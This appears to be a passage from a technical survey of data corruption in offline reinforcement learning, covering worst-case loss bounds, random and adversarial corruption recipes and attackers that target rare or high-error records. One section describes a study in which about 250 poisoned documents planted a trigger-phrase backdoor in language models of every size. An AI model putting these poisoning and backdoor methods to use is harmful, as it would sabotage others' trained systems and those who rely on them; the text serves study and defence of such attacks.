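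It would be useful to know whether $\zeta$ predicts harm better than $c$ or $m$ alone. Ye and colleagues show that their method's scores fall as $\zeta$ rises, but they raise it only by increasing the rate at a constant scale. Along each curve $\zeta$ is therefore a multiple of $c$, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. They also find that false next states do more damage than false rewards even when the next states have the lower $\zeta$, which suggests that the estimated total is a poor basis for comparing attacks on different parts of the record. A paper that reports only $\zeta$ omits information readers need, and it could easily report $c$ and $m$ separately.

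### What one percent can do to the rarest pair

The most important theoretical result on c-contamination is a lower bound that Zhang and colleagues prove in the offline paper: in the worst case, no learner can avoid a loss of order $dHc$. Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $d$ is the number of features in the linear formula that gives the rewards and transition probabilities. If the task is a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, $d$ is the number of pairs.

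Suppose there are 10 states with 5 actions each, giving 50 state-action pairs, and the adversary may change $c$ = 1% of 100,000 records, or 1,000. The rarest pair can have at most one fiftieth of the records, or 2,000, since otherwise the total would exceed 100,000. Even if it has 2,000, the adversary can falsify half of them by changing only that pair's records. With rewards of 0 or 1, this shifts the pair's mean reward by as much as 0.5, which is $dc$ = 50 × 0.01.

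Two possible worlds differ only in the reward for the rare pair. In both, a pair with more data gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time, and all other pairs give a reward of 0.

| | Familiar pair: true mean | Rare pair: true mean | Rare pair: recorded mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A, no corruption | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| World B, 1% corruption | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

In world B, about 1,000 of the rare pair's 2,000 records show a reward of 1, and the adversary changes them all to 0. The dataset then looks exactly like one from world A, so no statistical test can tell them apart. A learner that settles on the familiar pair loses 0.25 per step in world B, where the rare pair's average reward is 0.5, and one that settles on the rare pair loses the same amount in world A. Splitting its choices evenly is the best the learner can do, and it then loses 0.125 per step in either world. If an episode has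 100 steps and the agent can reach either pair almost at once, the total loss is 12.5, or $dHc/4$, and the best possible return in world B is 50.

The theorem guarantees this loss only with probability at least 1/4. The number of 1s among the rare pair's records varies by chance, and when it exceeds 1,000, the adversary can't erase them all.

More data would not help, because the adversary's budget grows with the dataset. With ten million records, the rare pair has up to 200,000, but the adversary may change 100,000. Choosing where to collect doesn't help much either, since the 2% already assumes the most even spread possible. With 100 pairs, the 1% budget would cover every record of the rarest one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once $d$ reaches $1/c$. They contrast this with estimating a single mean from contaminated data, where the error of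 good methods does not grow with the number of dimensions. An offline learner has to estimate 50 separate means from one shared dataset, and the adversary can use its whole budget on one of them.

The adversary in this argument needs surprisingly little power. Zhang and colleagues point out that it can change only the rewards and can plan from how often each state-action pair typically appears, without seeing the actual dataset. But it must be able to concentrate its changes on the rare pair. Random corruption of 1% of the records would hit about 20 of that pair's 2,000 and shift its mean reward by at most 0.01. The annotators with an agenda in the earlier example could concentrate their changes in the same way, falsifying 1% of all labels but half of those on one topic. When someone claims that a source of corruption is adversarial, it is therefore more useful to ask whether it can choose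 its targets than whether it has seen the data.

In online learning the known lower bound is much smaller. The online paper by Zhang and colleagues gives it as $c/(2(1-\gamma))$, which is 0.5 out of a possible return of 100 when $c$ = 1%, $\gamma$ = 0.99 and rewards are at most 1. The bound does not depend on the number of pairs, because an online learner can keep going back to a rare pair and the adversary can interfere in only 1% of the episodes. When the offline paper appeared, it was not known whether any learner could match this bound without outside help.

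### Why the learner may need to know the corruption rate

Many datasets cover some actions far better than others. Zhang and colleagues use a task with one state and two actions to prove that a learner learning from such a dataset needs to know $c$, or a close upper limit on it.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 records. Of these, 98,000 are for action B, with an average reward of 0.5. The other 2,000 are for action A, and 1,500 of them show a reward of 1, for an average of 0.75. If the data are clean, A is the better action. But an adversary allowed to change 1% of the records could have turned 1,000 of A's zeros into ones. A would then have had only 500 ones originally, an average of 0.25, and would be the worse action, even though the dataset looks the same in both cases.

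A learner that is guaranteed to find the best action given enough clean data must choose A here. If the data are corrupted, it loses 0.25 per choice. If A had only 1,000 records, the adversary could have invented all of them, and the loss could reach 0.5. No learner can be reliable on both clean and corrupted data without knowing which it has.

A learner that knows $c$ = 1% can work out that A's true average might be as low as 0.25 and choose B, whose average the adversary can hardly change. If the data were clean, though, choosing B loses 0.25. The guarantee of Zhang and colleagues accounts for this loss by becoming weaker when the policy used for comparison relies on actions that are rare in the dataset. If the dataset contained both actions equally often, 1,000 false rewards would shift either average by only 0.02, and the learner could do reasonably well without knowing $c$.

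This is awkward in practice because the owner of a dataset seldom knows what share of it is false, and the flagged labels in studies of preference data are at best a rough guide. Ye and colleagues also need $\zeta$ for their theorem, but in their experiments they instead tune the setting that depends on $\zeta$. They choose that setting separately for each robot and type of attack, which requires information an attacker would not supply.

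### What learners can guarantee

Upper bounds limit the loss of a particular algorithm. With good coverage, Zhang and colleagues reach a loss of order $H^3dc$ in the offline setting by replacing ordinary least squares with a regression method that resists contamination. This matches the lower bound in $d$ and $c$ but is larger by a factor of $H^2$. For 50 pairs, 10 steps and $c$ = 1%, it comes to 500 before any constants, although the return cannot exceed 10. An engineer can use such a bound to see how the loss grows, but not to estimate its size.

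With poor coverage the loss is of order $H^2d\sqrt{\kappa c}$, where $\kappa$ measures how much more often the comparison policy visits some part of the task than that part appears in the dataset. Because of the square root, reducing $c$ from 1% to 0.01% divides the loss by only 10, whereas a loss proportional to $c$ would be divided by 100.

For online learning, Zhang and colleagues prove that the standard natural policy gradient method has a loss of order $\sqrt{c}$ if the false rewards are bounded. A version that filters out suspicious data tolerates false rewards of any size, with a loss of order $c^{1/4}$. Neither method requires knowing $c$, but both require a policy that already explores the task well, according to the offline paper. The only earlier method for false rewards and transitions, according to the online paper, guarantees nothing once the number of corrupted episodes reaches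 about the square root of the total, which is 1,000 (0.1%) for a million episodes.

Ye and colleagues extend offline guarantees to nonlinear learners. Their method gives less weight to records from parts of the task with little other data, so an adversary who concentrates on a rare pair gains less from each false record. For linear tasks with good coverage, corruption adds a loss of order $d\zeta/n$, where $n$ is the number of episodes, and their lower bound has the same form. They scale the rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1. If the reward at each step is also at most $1/H$, false rewards in a fraction $c$ of the records add up to at most $cn$, and the loss is of order $dc$. With 50 pairs and 1% of records corrupted, $dc$ is 0.5, half of the largest possible return, which is in line with the result of Zhang and colleagues.

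Ye and colleagues present their linear result as an improvement on the offline paper, whose loss they describe as proportional to $\sqrt{\zeta}$. The comparison is a little unfair, because the square root appears in the offline paper's bound for poor coverage, while their own result relies on a well-explored dataset. With good coverage, the offline paper's bound is also linear in the corruption.

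### The bound for implicit Q-learning

Yang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why IQL holds up so well in their experiments. It compares the policy that IQL learns from corrupted data with the one it would have learned from clean data. Apart from ordinary imitation errors, the difference is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $M$ describes how well the data cover the policies that IQL tries to imitate. The term vanishes if $\zeta$ grows more slowly than $N$, which Yang and colleagues call a mild assumption. But an experiment that falsifies a fixed 30% of the records does not meet it, because $\zeta$ then grows in proportion to $N$.

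The constants are also large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, the values of two policies can differ by at most 100. Even with the best possible coverage, $M$ = 1, the corruption term is 20,000 times $\sqrt{\zeta/N}$. It falls below 100 only when $\zeta/N$ is less than 0.000025, which for a million records means a total corruption below 25. The proof also assumes that IQL has already found the optimal value function, but the experiments show that false next states seriously disrupt value learning.

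This version of $\zeta$ also counts false states and actions in a way that can make honest data look corrupted. For each record it adds $2\zeta_i + \log \zeta'_i$. As before, $\zeta_i$ covers rewards and next states. The ratio $\zeta'_i$ compares two policies in the recorded state: the true behaviour policy and the one inferred from the dataset by counting actions. It is the largest factor, over all actions, by which either policy's probability exceeds the other's. If the behaviour policy goes left or right with equal probability, and the dataset has 8 lefts and 2 rights for a state, the factors are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. So $\zeta'_i$ is 2.5 and its logarithm about 0.9, even though 8 lefts in 10 can easily happen by chance in honest data.

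In a continuous space the ratio becomes infinite. A hopper almost never returns to exactly the same state, so counting gives the recorded action a probability of 1 and every other action 0. The behaviour policy might well have chosen one of the others, which puts a zero in the ratio's denominator. Taking the logarithm, which Yang and colleagues rely on because $\zeta'_i$ "could be relatively large", doesn't help, since the logarithm of infinity is also infinite. One such record makes $\zeta$ infinite, and the theorem then permits any loss, even for clean data. The coverage constant $M$ has a similar problem because it divides by the share of records at an exact state and action.

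The theorem can therefore apply to tasks with few states and actions and plenty of data for each, but not to the robots in the paper. One could try to repair it by estimating the policy with a smooth curve instead of counts, because the ratio can then stay finite for torques between −1 and 1. But the result would depend on the amount of smoothing, and someone would have to redo the proof. IQL's good scores under several kinds of corruption are still a real finding, but for now the only support for its robustness is experimental.

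### Tasks in which few features matter

The factor $d$ is a particular problem for modern systems, which may describe a state with more features than there are records. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) assumes that only $s$ of the $d$ features affect the rewards and transitions, though the learner does not know which. The adversary inspects the finished dataset and may change a fraction $c$ of whole trajectories.

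If the data cover the optimal policy but perhaps little else, one method achieves a loss of order $H^3\sqrt{\kappa s c}$. With $d$ = 10,000 features, of which $s$ = 10 matter, and $c$ = 1%, the factor $\sqrt{sc}$ is 0.32. It would be 10 with $d$ in place of $s$. This method has to search through combinations of features, which takes far too long for large problems. With a faster regression method, the loss grows to order $H^3\sqrt{\kappa s}\,c^{1/4}$, and the corresponding factor $\sqrt{s}\,c^{1/4}$ is 1. Even then, one step of the algorithm has no known fast solution.

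The usual form of pessimism fails here because it lowers the estimated value of every state and action separately. The learner doesn't know which features matter, so it must allow for the worst possible selection of features each time. Tran and colleagues instead fix a policy first and then estimate its value pessimistically only at the starting state, which avoids adding up a worst case for every state along the way.

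With good coverage everywhere, their loss is of order $s\sqrt{c}$, and the offline method of Zhang and colleagues has a loss of order $\sqrt{d}\,c$ on the same scale, leaving out the factors for episode length and coverage. With 10,000 features, of which 10 are relevant, the two are equal at $c$ = 1%. Below that rate, the older bound from Zhang and colleagues is smaller, but it requires more records than features.

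This is consistent with the lower bound of order $dHc$, because in a plain table each state-action pair has its own transition probabilities, so every feature matters and $s$ equals $d$. Assuming sparsity helps only if the task is sparse, and a designer who relies on that assumption should have some reason to believe it.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

All the fractional budgets imply that adding clean data weakens the effect of a fixed number of poisoned records. If an adversary can insert only 250 records, $c$ falls by half whenever the dataset doubles, and bounds that depend on $c$ fall with it. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this by training language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number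 of Poison Samples*). The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and then gibberish. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. Hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger is called a backdoor. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create it at every model size, but 100 did not work reliably. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. If success had depended on the poisoned fraction, that model should have needed over 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

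The rare pair explains why this is possible. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so the poisoned ones supply nearly all the evidence about what follows it, however large the rest of the dataset is. The corruption rate is tiny overall but close to 100% among documents that contain the trigger. The bounds in this section also apply to a different kind of harm, the loss of expected return in the ordinary task. A backdoor that ordinary users never trigger causes almost no such loss.

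The experiment concerned text prediction, not learning from rewards, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. It does not show that 250 false records would ruin a robot's policy, or that an attacker could lower a model's general quality with so few. A corruption model should specify how the budget changes as the dataset grows. A stranger who publishes web pages can add a limited number of documents and can't delete anyone else's, so a fixed count of additions describes this attacker better than a percentage. A faulty sensor or a careless workforce keeps producing errors as long as collection continues, so a constant rate makes sense in those cases.

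## Generating random corruption

An experimenter who has settled on a corruption rate $c$ and a scale $m$ still has to draw the actual changes. Most papers on corrupted offline data do this with the procedure of Yang and colleagues, which starts from a finished dataset of $N$ records, picks $cN$ of them at random, and changes one part of each. A state $s$ with $d$ coordinates becomes

$$\hat{s} = s + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{std}(s), \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-m, m]^{d},$$

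where $\mathrm{std}(s)$ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate over the whole dataset. Every coordinate gets its own draw, and all values between $-m$ and $m$ are equally likely. Multiplying by the standard deviation allows the same $m$ to serve for heights in metres and for speeds. Actions and next states get the same treatment, each with their own standard deviations. Rewards do not: the procedure discards the true reward and puts a draw from $\mathrm{Uniform}[-30m, 30m]$ in its place. The main experiments use $c$ = 30% and $m$ = 1.

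Suppose that heights in a hopper dataset have a standard deviation of 0.15 m and torques one of 0.6 (both invented). For the hopper record used earlier, the draws might turn out like this:

| Entry | True value | Draw | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State: height | 1.25 m | 0.8 | 1.25 + 0.12 = 1.37 m |
| Action: thigh torque | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04 |
| Action: foot torque | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 − 0.30 = −0.20 |
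| Reward | 3.00 | −17.4 | −17.4 |
| Next state: height | 1.26 m | −0.6 | 1.26 − 0.09 = 1.17 m |

Most experiments change only one of the four parts. If only the state changes here, the hopper seems to sink from 1.37 m to 1.26 m within 0.008 seconds, at about 14 m per second. The state's other ten coordinates also change, each by a separate random draw, so the corrupted state may combine a posture and a speed that never occur together.

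Yang and colleagues describe this in their main text as noise "at a scale of 1 standard deviation", where one standard deviation is the largest possible change. The average change is half of that, and the noise itself has a standard deviation of $m/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. The phrase is easy to misread as normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, which would produce errors about 1.7 times as large.

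### The factor of 30 for rewards

A typical hopper reward is around 3, so most draws between −30 and 30 are several times larger in magnitude than any reward the robot could earn. Yang and colleagues explain the wide range by saying that offline learners tended to withstand small random errors in the rewards, as Anqi Li and colleagues had also observed in 2023, but failed when the errors were large. Xu and colleagues use the same factor, give the same explanation, and also apply it to simulated kitchen and robot-hand tasks.

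The resilience is less surprising given that the false rewards average zero. With $c$ = 30%, the expected recorded reward is 0.7 times the true one, so all rewards shrink in the same proportion and the ranking of policies stays the same. The range of the false rewards affects only the scatter. If the true reward is 3, the recorded rewards have a standard deviation of 1.4 when the false ones lie between −1 and 1, and of 9.6 when they lie between −30 and 30. A learner that effectively averages over 100 similar records estimates the reward at 2.1, give or take 0.14 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. The larger uncertainty is enough to make a mediocre action look better than a good one.

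The choice of 30 is slightly at odds with the idea of random corruption, in which changes are supposed to be drawn without regard to the harm they do. Each draw is made without regard to harm, but Yang and colleagues widened the distribution because narrower ones did too little damage. This choice is reasonable for a stress test, but it provides no evidence about the size of reward errors in practice.

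The factor is also in units of reward, not standard deviations. In a task where the true rewards are 0 or 1, the same formula would produce errors of up to 30 times the largest true reward. So $m$ = 1 does not mean the same strength for rewards as for states, or for rewards in two different tasks. Stating the width as a multiple of the rewards' own standard deviation would make the strength of reward corruption comparable between tasks.

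### A Gaussian version with much smaller state noise

Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, use a different recipe. Their learner copies recorded actions but gives less weight to trajectories that look unlike a small set of trusted ones. To test it, they corrupt D4RL data in four ways:

| | Yang and colleagues | Pandian and Baheri |
|---|---|---|
| State | Uniform noise of up to 1 standard deviation | Gaussian noise of 0.05 standard deviations |
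| Action | Uniform noise of up to 1 standard deviation | Gaussian noise of 0.8 times the "typical action range", then clipped |
| Reward | Replaced by a draw between −30 and 30 | Every positive reward changes sign |
| Next state | Uniform noise of up to 1 standard deviation | Next states in the later part of a trajectory change places at random |
| $c$ is a fraction of | Records | Whole trajectories |

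Gaussian noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, and its size is measured by its standard deviation. By this measure, the uniform state noise (0.58) is more than eleven times as large as the Gaussian state noise (0.05). For the hopper's height in the example, the typical error is 8.7 cm with uniform noise and 7.5 mm with Gaussian noise. An error of 7.5 mm looks more like the ordinary imprecision of a working sensor than the sensor failure that Pandian and Baheri say their state noise simulates.

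The gap in effect is even wider, because many calculations depend on the square of the noise. Suppose a learner fits a straight line that predicts the action from one coordinate of the state. Random errors in that coordinate flatten the line, dividing its slope by $1 + v$, where $v$ is the average squared error over all records, with errors measured in standard deviations of the coordinate. With uniform noise in 30% of the records, $v$ = 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, and the slope is 9% too small. With the Gaussian noise in every trajectory, $v$ = 0.0025, and the slope is 0.25% too small.

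For actions, by contrast, Pandian and Baheri's noise is stronger than the uniform noise. They do not define the typical action range. For torques between −1 and 1, it could be the full width of 2 or the distance of 1 from zero to the limit, so their noise has a standard deviation of 1.6 or 0.8 before clipping. The uniform noise would have a standard deviation of 0.35 if torques vary by 0.6. Any comparison between state and action corruption in their experiment therefore also compares very weak noise on states with very strong noise on actions.

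Shuffling next states is a clever way to corrupt the dynamics. Each stored next state is a real state from the same trajectory, so no check of individual values can find anything odd, but it no longer follows from the state and action beside it. If the recorded heights after four steps are 1.20, 1.26, 1.31 and 1.27 m, the shuffled column might be 1.31, 1.20, 1.27 and 1.26 m. The errors are also larger than those from uniform noise. Two states picked independently from the same distribution differ by a typical 1.41 standard deviations per coordinate, compared with 0.58. (Within a short stretch of a smooth movement the difference would be smaller.)

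In the reward corruption, only the choice of trajectories is random. Every positive reward in a chosen trajectory changes sign, so 3 becomes −3, while negative rewards stay the same. Pandian and Baheri say this models an adversary who penalises good behaviour. Unlike the draws between −30 and 30, these errors do not average out to zero. If all true rewards are positive and a fraction $c$ of trajectories is corrupted, the expected recorded reward is $1-2c$ times the true one, which is negative when $c$ exceeds one half.

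### Tails, limits and clipping

Two noise distributions with the same standard deviation can test a learner differently. Uniform noise with $m$ = 1 never moves a coordinate by more than one standard deviation of that coordinate in the data. Gaussian noise of equal spread does so in about one draw in 12, and moves it by more than two in about one draw in 1,900. If an experimenter corrupts 60,000 hopper states with 11 coordinates each, the Gaussian version contains about 350 errors of more than two standard deviations and the uniform version contains none. A learner that minimises squared error reacts strongly to such outliers, and a method designed to discount them has little opportunity to show an advantage when the noise in the states is uniform. Neither distribution models a sensor fault that occasionally produces a reading of 999.

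Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it has no corruption scale $m$ in the sense of a largest change allowed per coordinate. A proof that relies on such a limit therefore does not cover Gaussian noise unless the experimenter truncates the distribution.

*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has a mismatch in the other direction. Its method trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, to find and repair corrupted records. The theory assumes that these records contain scaled Gaussian noise, but the random corruption in the experiments uses the uniform formula. The method still repairs the uniform noise well, so the mismatch seems harmless there. The size of the noise may matter more. According to the paper's formula, the signal that separates corrupted from clean records grows with the square of the noise scale, so it would be about 130 times weaker at 0.05 standard deviations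 than at 0.58. A detector that works on the usual benchmark could therefore miss most of the smaller errors, though these also do less harm.

The corrupted thigh torque in the example is 1.04, but the hopper's motors only accept torques between −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues' formula for random action noise does not keep torques within this range. The owner of the data could find records like this one by looking for torques that the robot cannot apply.

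Pandian and Baheri clip their noisy actions, presumably to the permitted range. Clipping removes impossible values but creates a new pattern, because many torques lie exactly at the limits. With noise of 0.8, about 21% of actions whose true torque was 0 end up at −1 or 1, and with noise of 1.6 about 53% do.

Clipping also introduces a bias. Unclipped noise averages zero, so a learner that fits the average action for each state can largely recover the true one. But if the true torque is 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8, clipping cuts off upward errors at 1 and leaves downward errors almost unaffected, so the average recorded torque is only 0.63. The learner would then apply too little torque in the states where the behaviour policy applied the most. An experimenter who clips should report it, since the resulting noise no longer follows the formula.

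### Errors that arrive one at a time

The uniform recipe picks each record independently. At a rate of 30%, a run of corrupted records lasts 1.4 records on average, and the chance that any given record begins a run of ten or more is about six in a million. Failures that last for minutes, such as a drifting or frozen sensor, almost never occur in such data.

Scattered errors are easier to handle for methods that look at neighbouring steps. Xu and colleagues feed their sequence model 20 steps at a time, of which about 14 have a true state if 30% of the states are false. Liu and colleagues' detector judges each step in the context of the steps before and after it. A single false height between two true ones is easy to spot and correct. If the same number of errors came in long blocks, some stretches of 20 steps would contain no true height, and their false heights might be consistent with each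 other.

Pandian and Baheri corrupt whole trajectories, which comes closer to a constant bias or a drift. But they draw new state noise at every step, so the noise still does not behave like either one.

An easy way to generate bursts is to let a fault begin with one small probability at each step and end with another. If these probabilities are 0.0043 and 0.01, about 30% of the records are corrupted, as in the usual experiments, but in blocks that last 100 records on average. Drawing one $\lambda$ at the start of a block and keeping it throughout simulates a biased sensor, and increasing it slightly at every step simulates a drifting one. If the rate $c$ and the scale $m$ are the same as in the standard test, comparing results on the two tests would show how much a method depends on errors being isolated.

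### Noise in the file and noise in the motors

The word "corruption" also appears in papers where every record is true. What decides the matter is the point at which noise enters the action. Suppose that a controller chooses a foot torque of 0.1 and that noise adds 0.3:

| Where the noise enters | Torque applied | Torque recorded | Does the next state follow from the recorded torque? |
|---|---|---|---|
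| In the file, after collection | 0.1 | 0.4 | No |
| Before the robot acts and the software logs the action | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| In the motor, after the software has logged the action | 0.4 | 0.1 | Only by way of the motor's error |

The formula for random action noise produces the first row. In the second row, the robot did push with 0.4 and moved accordingly. The action may have been clumsy, but the record of its effect is correct, so the corruption rate for data like this is zero, however much noise the experimenter adds.

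The third row is harder to classify. If the motor will be just as unreliable when the trained policy runs, its errors belong to the environment, and the record is a fair sample of what happens after a command of 0.1. If the final robot has a better motor, the record misrepresents how that robot will respond to the command.

Two papers from 2026 that test robustness to "corruption" appear to belong in the second row. Both use OGBench, a newer collection of datasets and simulated tasks for offline learning. *Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) uses one task in which a robot arm moves a cube and one in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze. It changes the data-collection rule so that 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions are uniformly random. Since the change is in the collection rule, presumably the robot carried out these actions and the dataset records their real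 consequences.

*Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (Li and Levine, 2026) examines "data corruption" using OGBench's "noisy" datasets, which were collected by an expert policy with Gaussian noise added to its actions. Li and Levine note that these data cover a broader range of states, which could happen only if the robot executed the noisy actions. Under the same heading, they test maze datasets made up of short trajectory segments from the same expert policies as the standard data, though shortening the trajectories does not make any record false.

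Experiments with executed noise test whether a method can learn from a poor demonstrator. For a learner that copies actions, executed noise may differ little from false records, since the learner imitates the bad actions in either case. For a learner that estimates values, the difference is large. A true record of a random push provides evidence about an action that the expert would never have tried, and the steps after it show how the expert recovers. A false record of the same push pairs it with the consequences of another action. Good results under executed noise therefore don't show that a method tolerates falsified actions. Readers can usually tell which kind of corruption a paper used by checking whether the researchers collected new data in the simulator or edited an existing file.

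### Storage by record or by trajectory

A false state in a trajectory file, the format Xu and colleagues use, spoils two records, but in the separate records of Yang and colleagues it spoils only one. The same rate $c$ therefore means different things in the two formats. If an experimenter changes 30% of the states in a trajectory file, a learner that reads it as separate records will find:

- a false $s$ with a true $s'$ in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the records;
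- a true $s$ with a false $s'$ in another 21%;
- two false states in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

In total, 51% of the records are false, compared with 30% in a set of separate records. The trajectory version also combines two attacks that Yang and colleagues test separately, one on states and one on next states. Scores for "state corruption at 30%" are therefore not comparable between the two papers. Decision Transformer reads trajectories in both papers. Yang and colleagues point out that the two attacks are identical for this learner, and they list the same scores for both attacks.

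Storing separate records has a weakness as a model of corruption, because most states are stored twice. When the experimenter changes only the states, the true value of almost every changed state remains as the next state of the preceding record. D4RL files keep the steps in order, so a suspicious owner could copy these values back and, in an episode of 1,000 steps, repair every state but the first. The owner could repair corrupted next states in the same way, using the records that follow. The learners in these experiments do not make these repairs, but any real owner who noticed the mismatch would. A trajectory file stores each state only once, so false states are consistent from one record to the next and much harder to undo.

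### Corrupting all four parts at once

Yang and colleagues also test a mixed attack. They pick $cN$ records at random and corrupt the states, then pick again for the actions, again for the rewards and again for the next states. Some records get picked more than once and others not at all. With $c$ = 30%, a record remains entirely true only if all four rounds miss it, which happens with probability $0.7^4$ = 0.24. The attack therefore touches 76% of the records:

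| False parts in the record | Share of records |
|---|---|
| None | 24.0% |
| One | 41.2% |
| Two | 26.5% |
| Three | 7.6% |
| Four | 0.8% |

The mixed experiments in the paper corrupt each part of a record at a rate of 10% or 20%, which leaves at least one false entry in 34% or 59% of the records, respectively. The proportion that matters depends on the learner. Behaviour cloning uses only states and actions, so at the 20% rate, 36% of the records give it a false state or action. A guarantee for c-contamination counts a record as corrupted if any part of it is false, so it would have to allow for 59%.

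When data are stored as trajectories, each step has three parts: a state, an action and a reward. Corrupting each part independently at 30% touches 66% of the steps. If the steps are stored as separate records, each record also contains the next step's state, and the figure rises to 76%. Liu and colleagues corrupt states, actions and rewards as triplets. If a single draw selects the step and all three parts change together, a rate of 30% touches 30% of the steps and leaves the other 70% clean. This suits a method that discards suspicious steps, which would have few clean steps left if the errors were independent. To keep errors independent across four parts but touch only 30% of the records, the rate for each part should be about 8.5%.

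## Generating adversarial corruption

An adversary who can raise or lower a recorded height by one standard deviation would choose the more damaging direction. Yang and colleagues therefore define an adversarial version of each of their random attacks, with the same two settings, the rate $c$ and the scale $m$. For states, actions and next states, the adversarial version searches the permitted range for the most damaging value instead of drawing one at random.

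### Searching with a reference agent

The search requires some way to tell good states and actions from bad ones. Yang and colleagues obtain it by training a reference agent on the clean dataset before they corrupt anything. The agent is EDAC, a pessimistic method that trains several Q-networks side by side, and the average of these networks gives the estimate $Q_{\text{ref}}$. To corrupt states, they proceed as follows:

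1. Pick $cN$ records at random.
2. For each one, write the false state as $\hat{s} = s + z \cdot \mathrm{std}(s)$, where $z$ has one entry per coordinate and every entry starts somewhere between $-m$ and $m$.
3. Calculate how $Q_{\text{ref}}(\hat{s}, a)$ changes with each entry of $z$, and shift the entry by 0.01 times this slope in the direction that lowers $Q_{\text{ref}}$.
4. Move any entry that has left the range back to the nearest limit.
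5. After 100 rounds of steps 3 and 4, store $\hat{s}$ in place of $s$.

This method is called projected gradient descent, and step 4 is the projection. Suppose heights have a standard deviation of 0.15 m, $m$ = 1, and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ falls by 20 for each standard deviation that the hopper's torso is lowered. If the entry for height starts at 0.3, each round lowers it by 0.2, and it reaches the limit of −1 after seven rounds. The stored height is then 1.10 m instead of 1.25 m.

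The advantage of adversarial corruption over random noise grows with the number of coordinates. If a change of one standard deviation in any of the hopper's 11 coordinates alters $Q_{\text{ref}}$ by 5, the search lowers the value by 55. Uniform noise of the same scale pushes some coordinates one way and some the other, so its typical effect is about 10, and it raises the value as often as it lowers it.

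For actions, the search minimises $Q_{\text{ref}}(s, \hat{a})$ in the same way. For next states, it minimises $Q_{\text{ref}}(\hat{s}', \pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat{s}'))$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference agent's policy, so the action adapts as the state changes. The three searches produce different kinds of false lesson:

| Part changed | What the search finds | What the false record teaches |
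|---|---|---|
| State | A nearby state in which the recorded action would work badly | This action succeeds in a situation where it would really fail |
| Action | A nearby action that would work badly in the recorded state | This bad action leads to a good outcome |
| Next state | A nearby state from which even the reference agent would do badly | This good action leads to a poor outcome |

The first two attacks make bad choices look good, and the third makes good choices look bad. If the true next state is worth 250 and the false one 195, the Bellman target falls by 0.99 × 55, or about 54. An ordinary hopper reward is around 3, so reversing its sign would lower the same target by only about 6. The first two attacks also harm behaviour cloning, which copies the bad state-action pairs they create.

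"Bad" here means that the reference networks assign a low value. The search can combine a posture and a speed that no robot in the data ever had, and the networks may be wrong about the value of such a combination. Terminology also varies between papers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), whose own attack targets preference labels, uses "action poisoning" to mean changing an agent's action before it takes effect. As with executed noise, the records can still be accurate after such a change.

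### Reversing the sign of the reward

Rewards need no search and no reference agent. Yang and colleagues replace the reward $r$ in the chosen records with $-m \times r$, so at $m$ = 1 a reward of 3 becomes −3. This sounds like the perfect way to teach the opposite of the task, but the random choice of records weakens it. On average, the recorded reward for any state and action is

$$(1 - c(1+m)) \times r,$$

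which at $c$ = 30% and $m$ = 1 is 0.4 times the true reward. As with random rewards, the ranking of policies stays the same. To reverse it at this rate, $m$ would have to exceed 2.33.

By this measure, the adversarial attack is weaker than the random one at $m$ = 1. For a true reward of 3, sign reversal gives recorded rewards with an average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with 2.1 and 9.6 for the random attack. A learner that averages over similar records needs only about a quarter as many to overcome sign reversal as to overcome the random attack. An adversary that could choose which records to corrupt would do far more damage by reversing every reward for a few important actions and leaving the others unchanged.

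### Choosing the records to corrupt

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much an attacker loses by picking records at random. Their better-informed attackers look for records with a large temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the Bellman target and the current estimate of $Q(s,a)$. Such records pull hardest on the network during training. These are the raw returns of conservative Q-learning on the Walker2d robot in the first of their seven attack settings:

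| Attack | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 3,718 |
| Random noise on random records | 3,152 |
| Gradient search on random records | 2,129 |
| Gradient search on records with large errors | 929 |
| The same, with larger changes where the error is larger | 681 |

The benchmark adversary corresponds to the third row, so in this test choosing better records more than halved the return again. The result is less clear for other learners. In three of the seven settings against IQL, gradient search did more damage on random records than on records with large errors. The source is a short technical report that credits a well-known attack to the wrong researchers, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

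The benchmark adversary also treats each record on its own. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attack short sequences of steps instead. They sort state-action pairs into a few groups (eight for Walker2d) and describe each sequence, usually five steps long, by the order of its groups. They then find the rarest patterns and slightly alter the states and actions so that these sequences resemble common ones. In a driving dataset that mostly shows going straight, for example, the attack might remove the few examples of turning.

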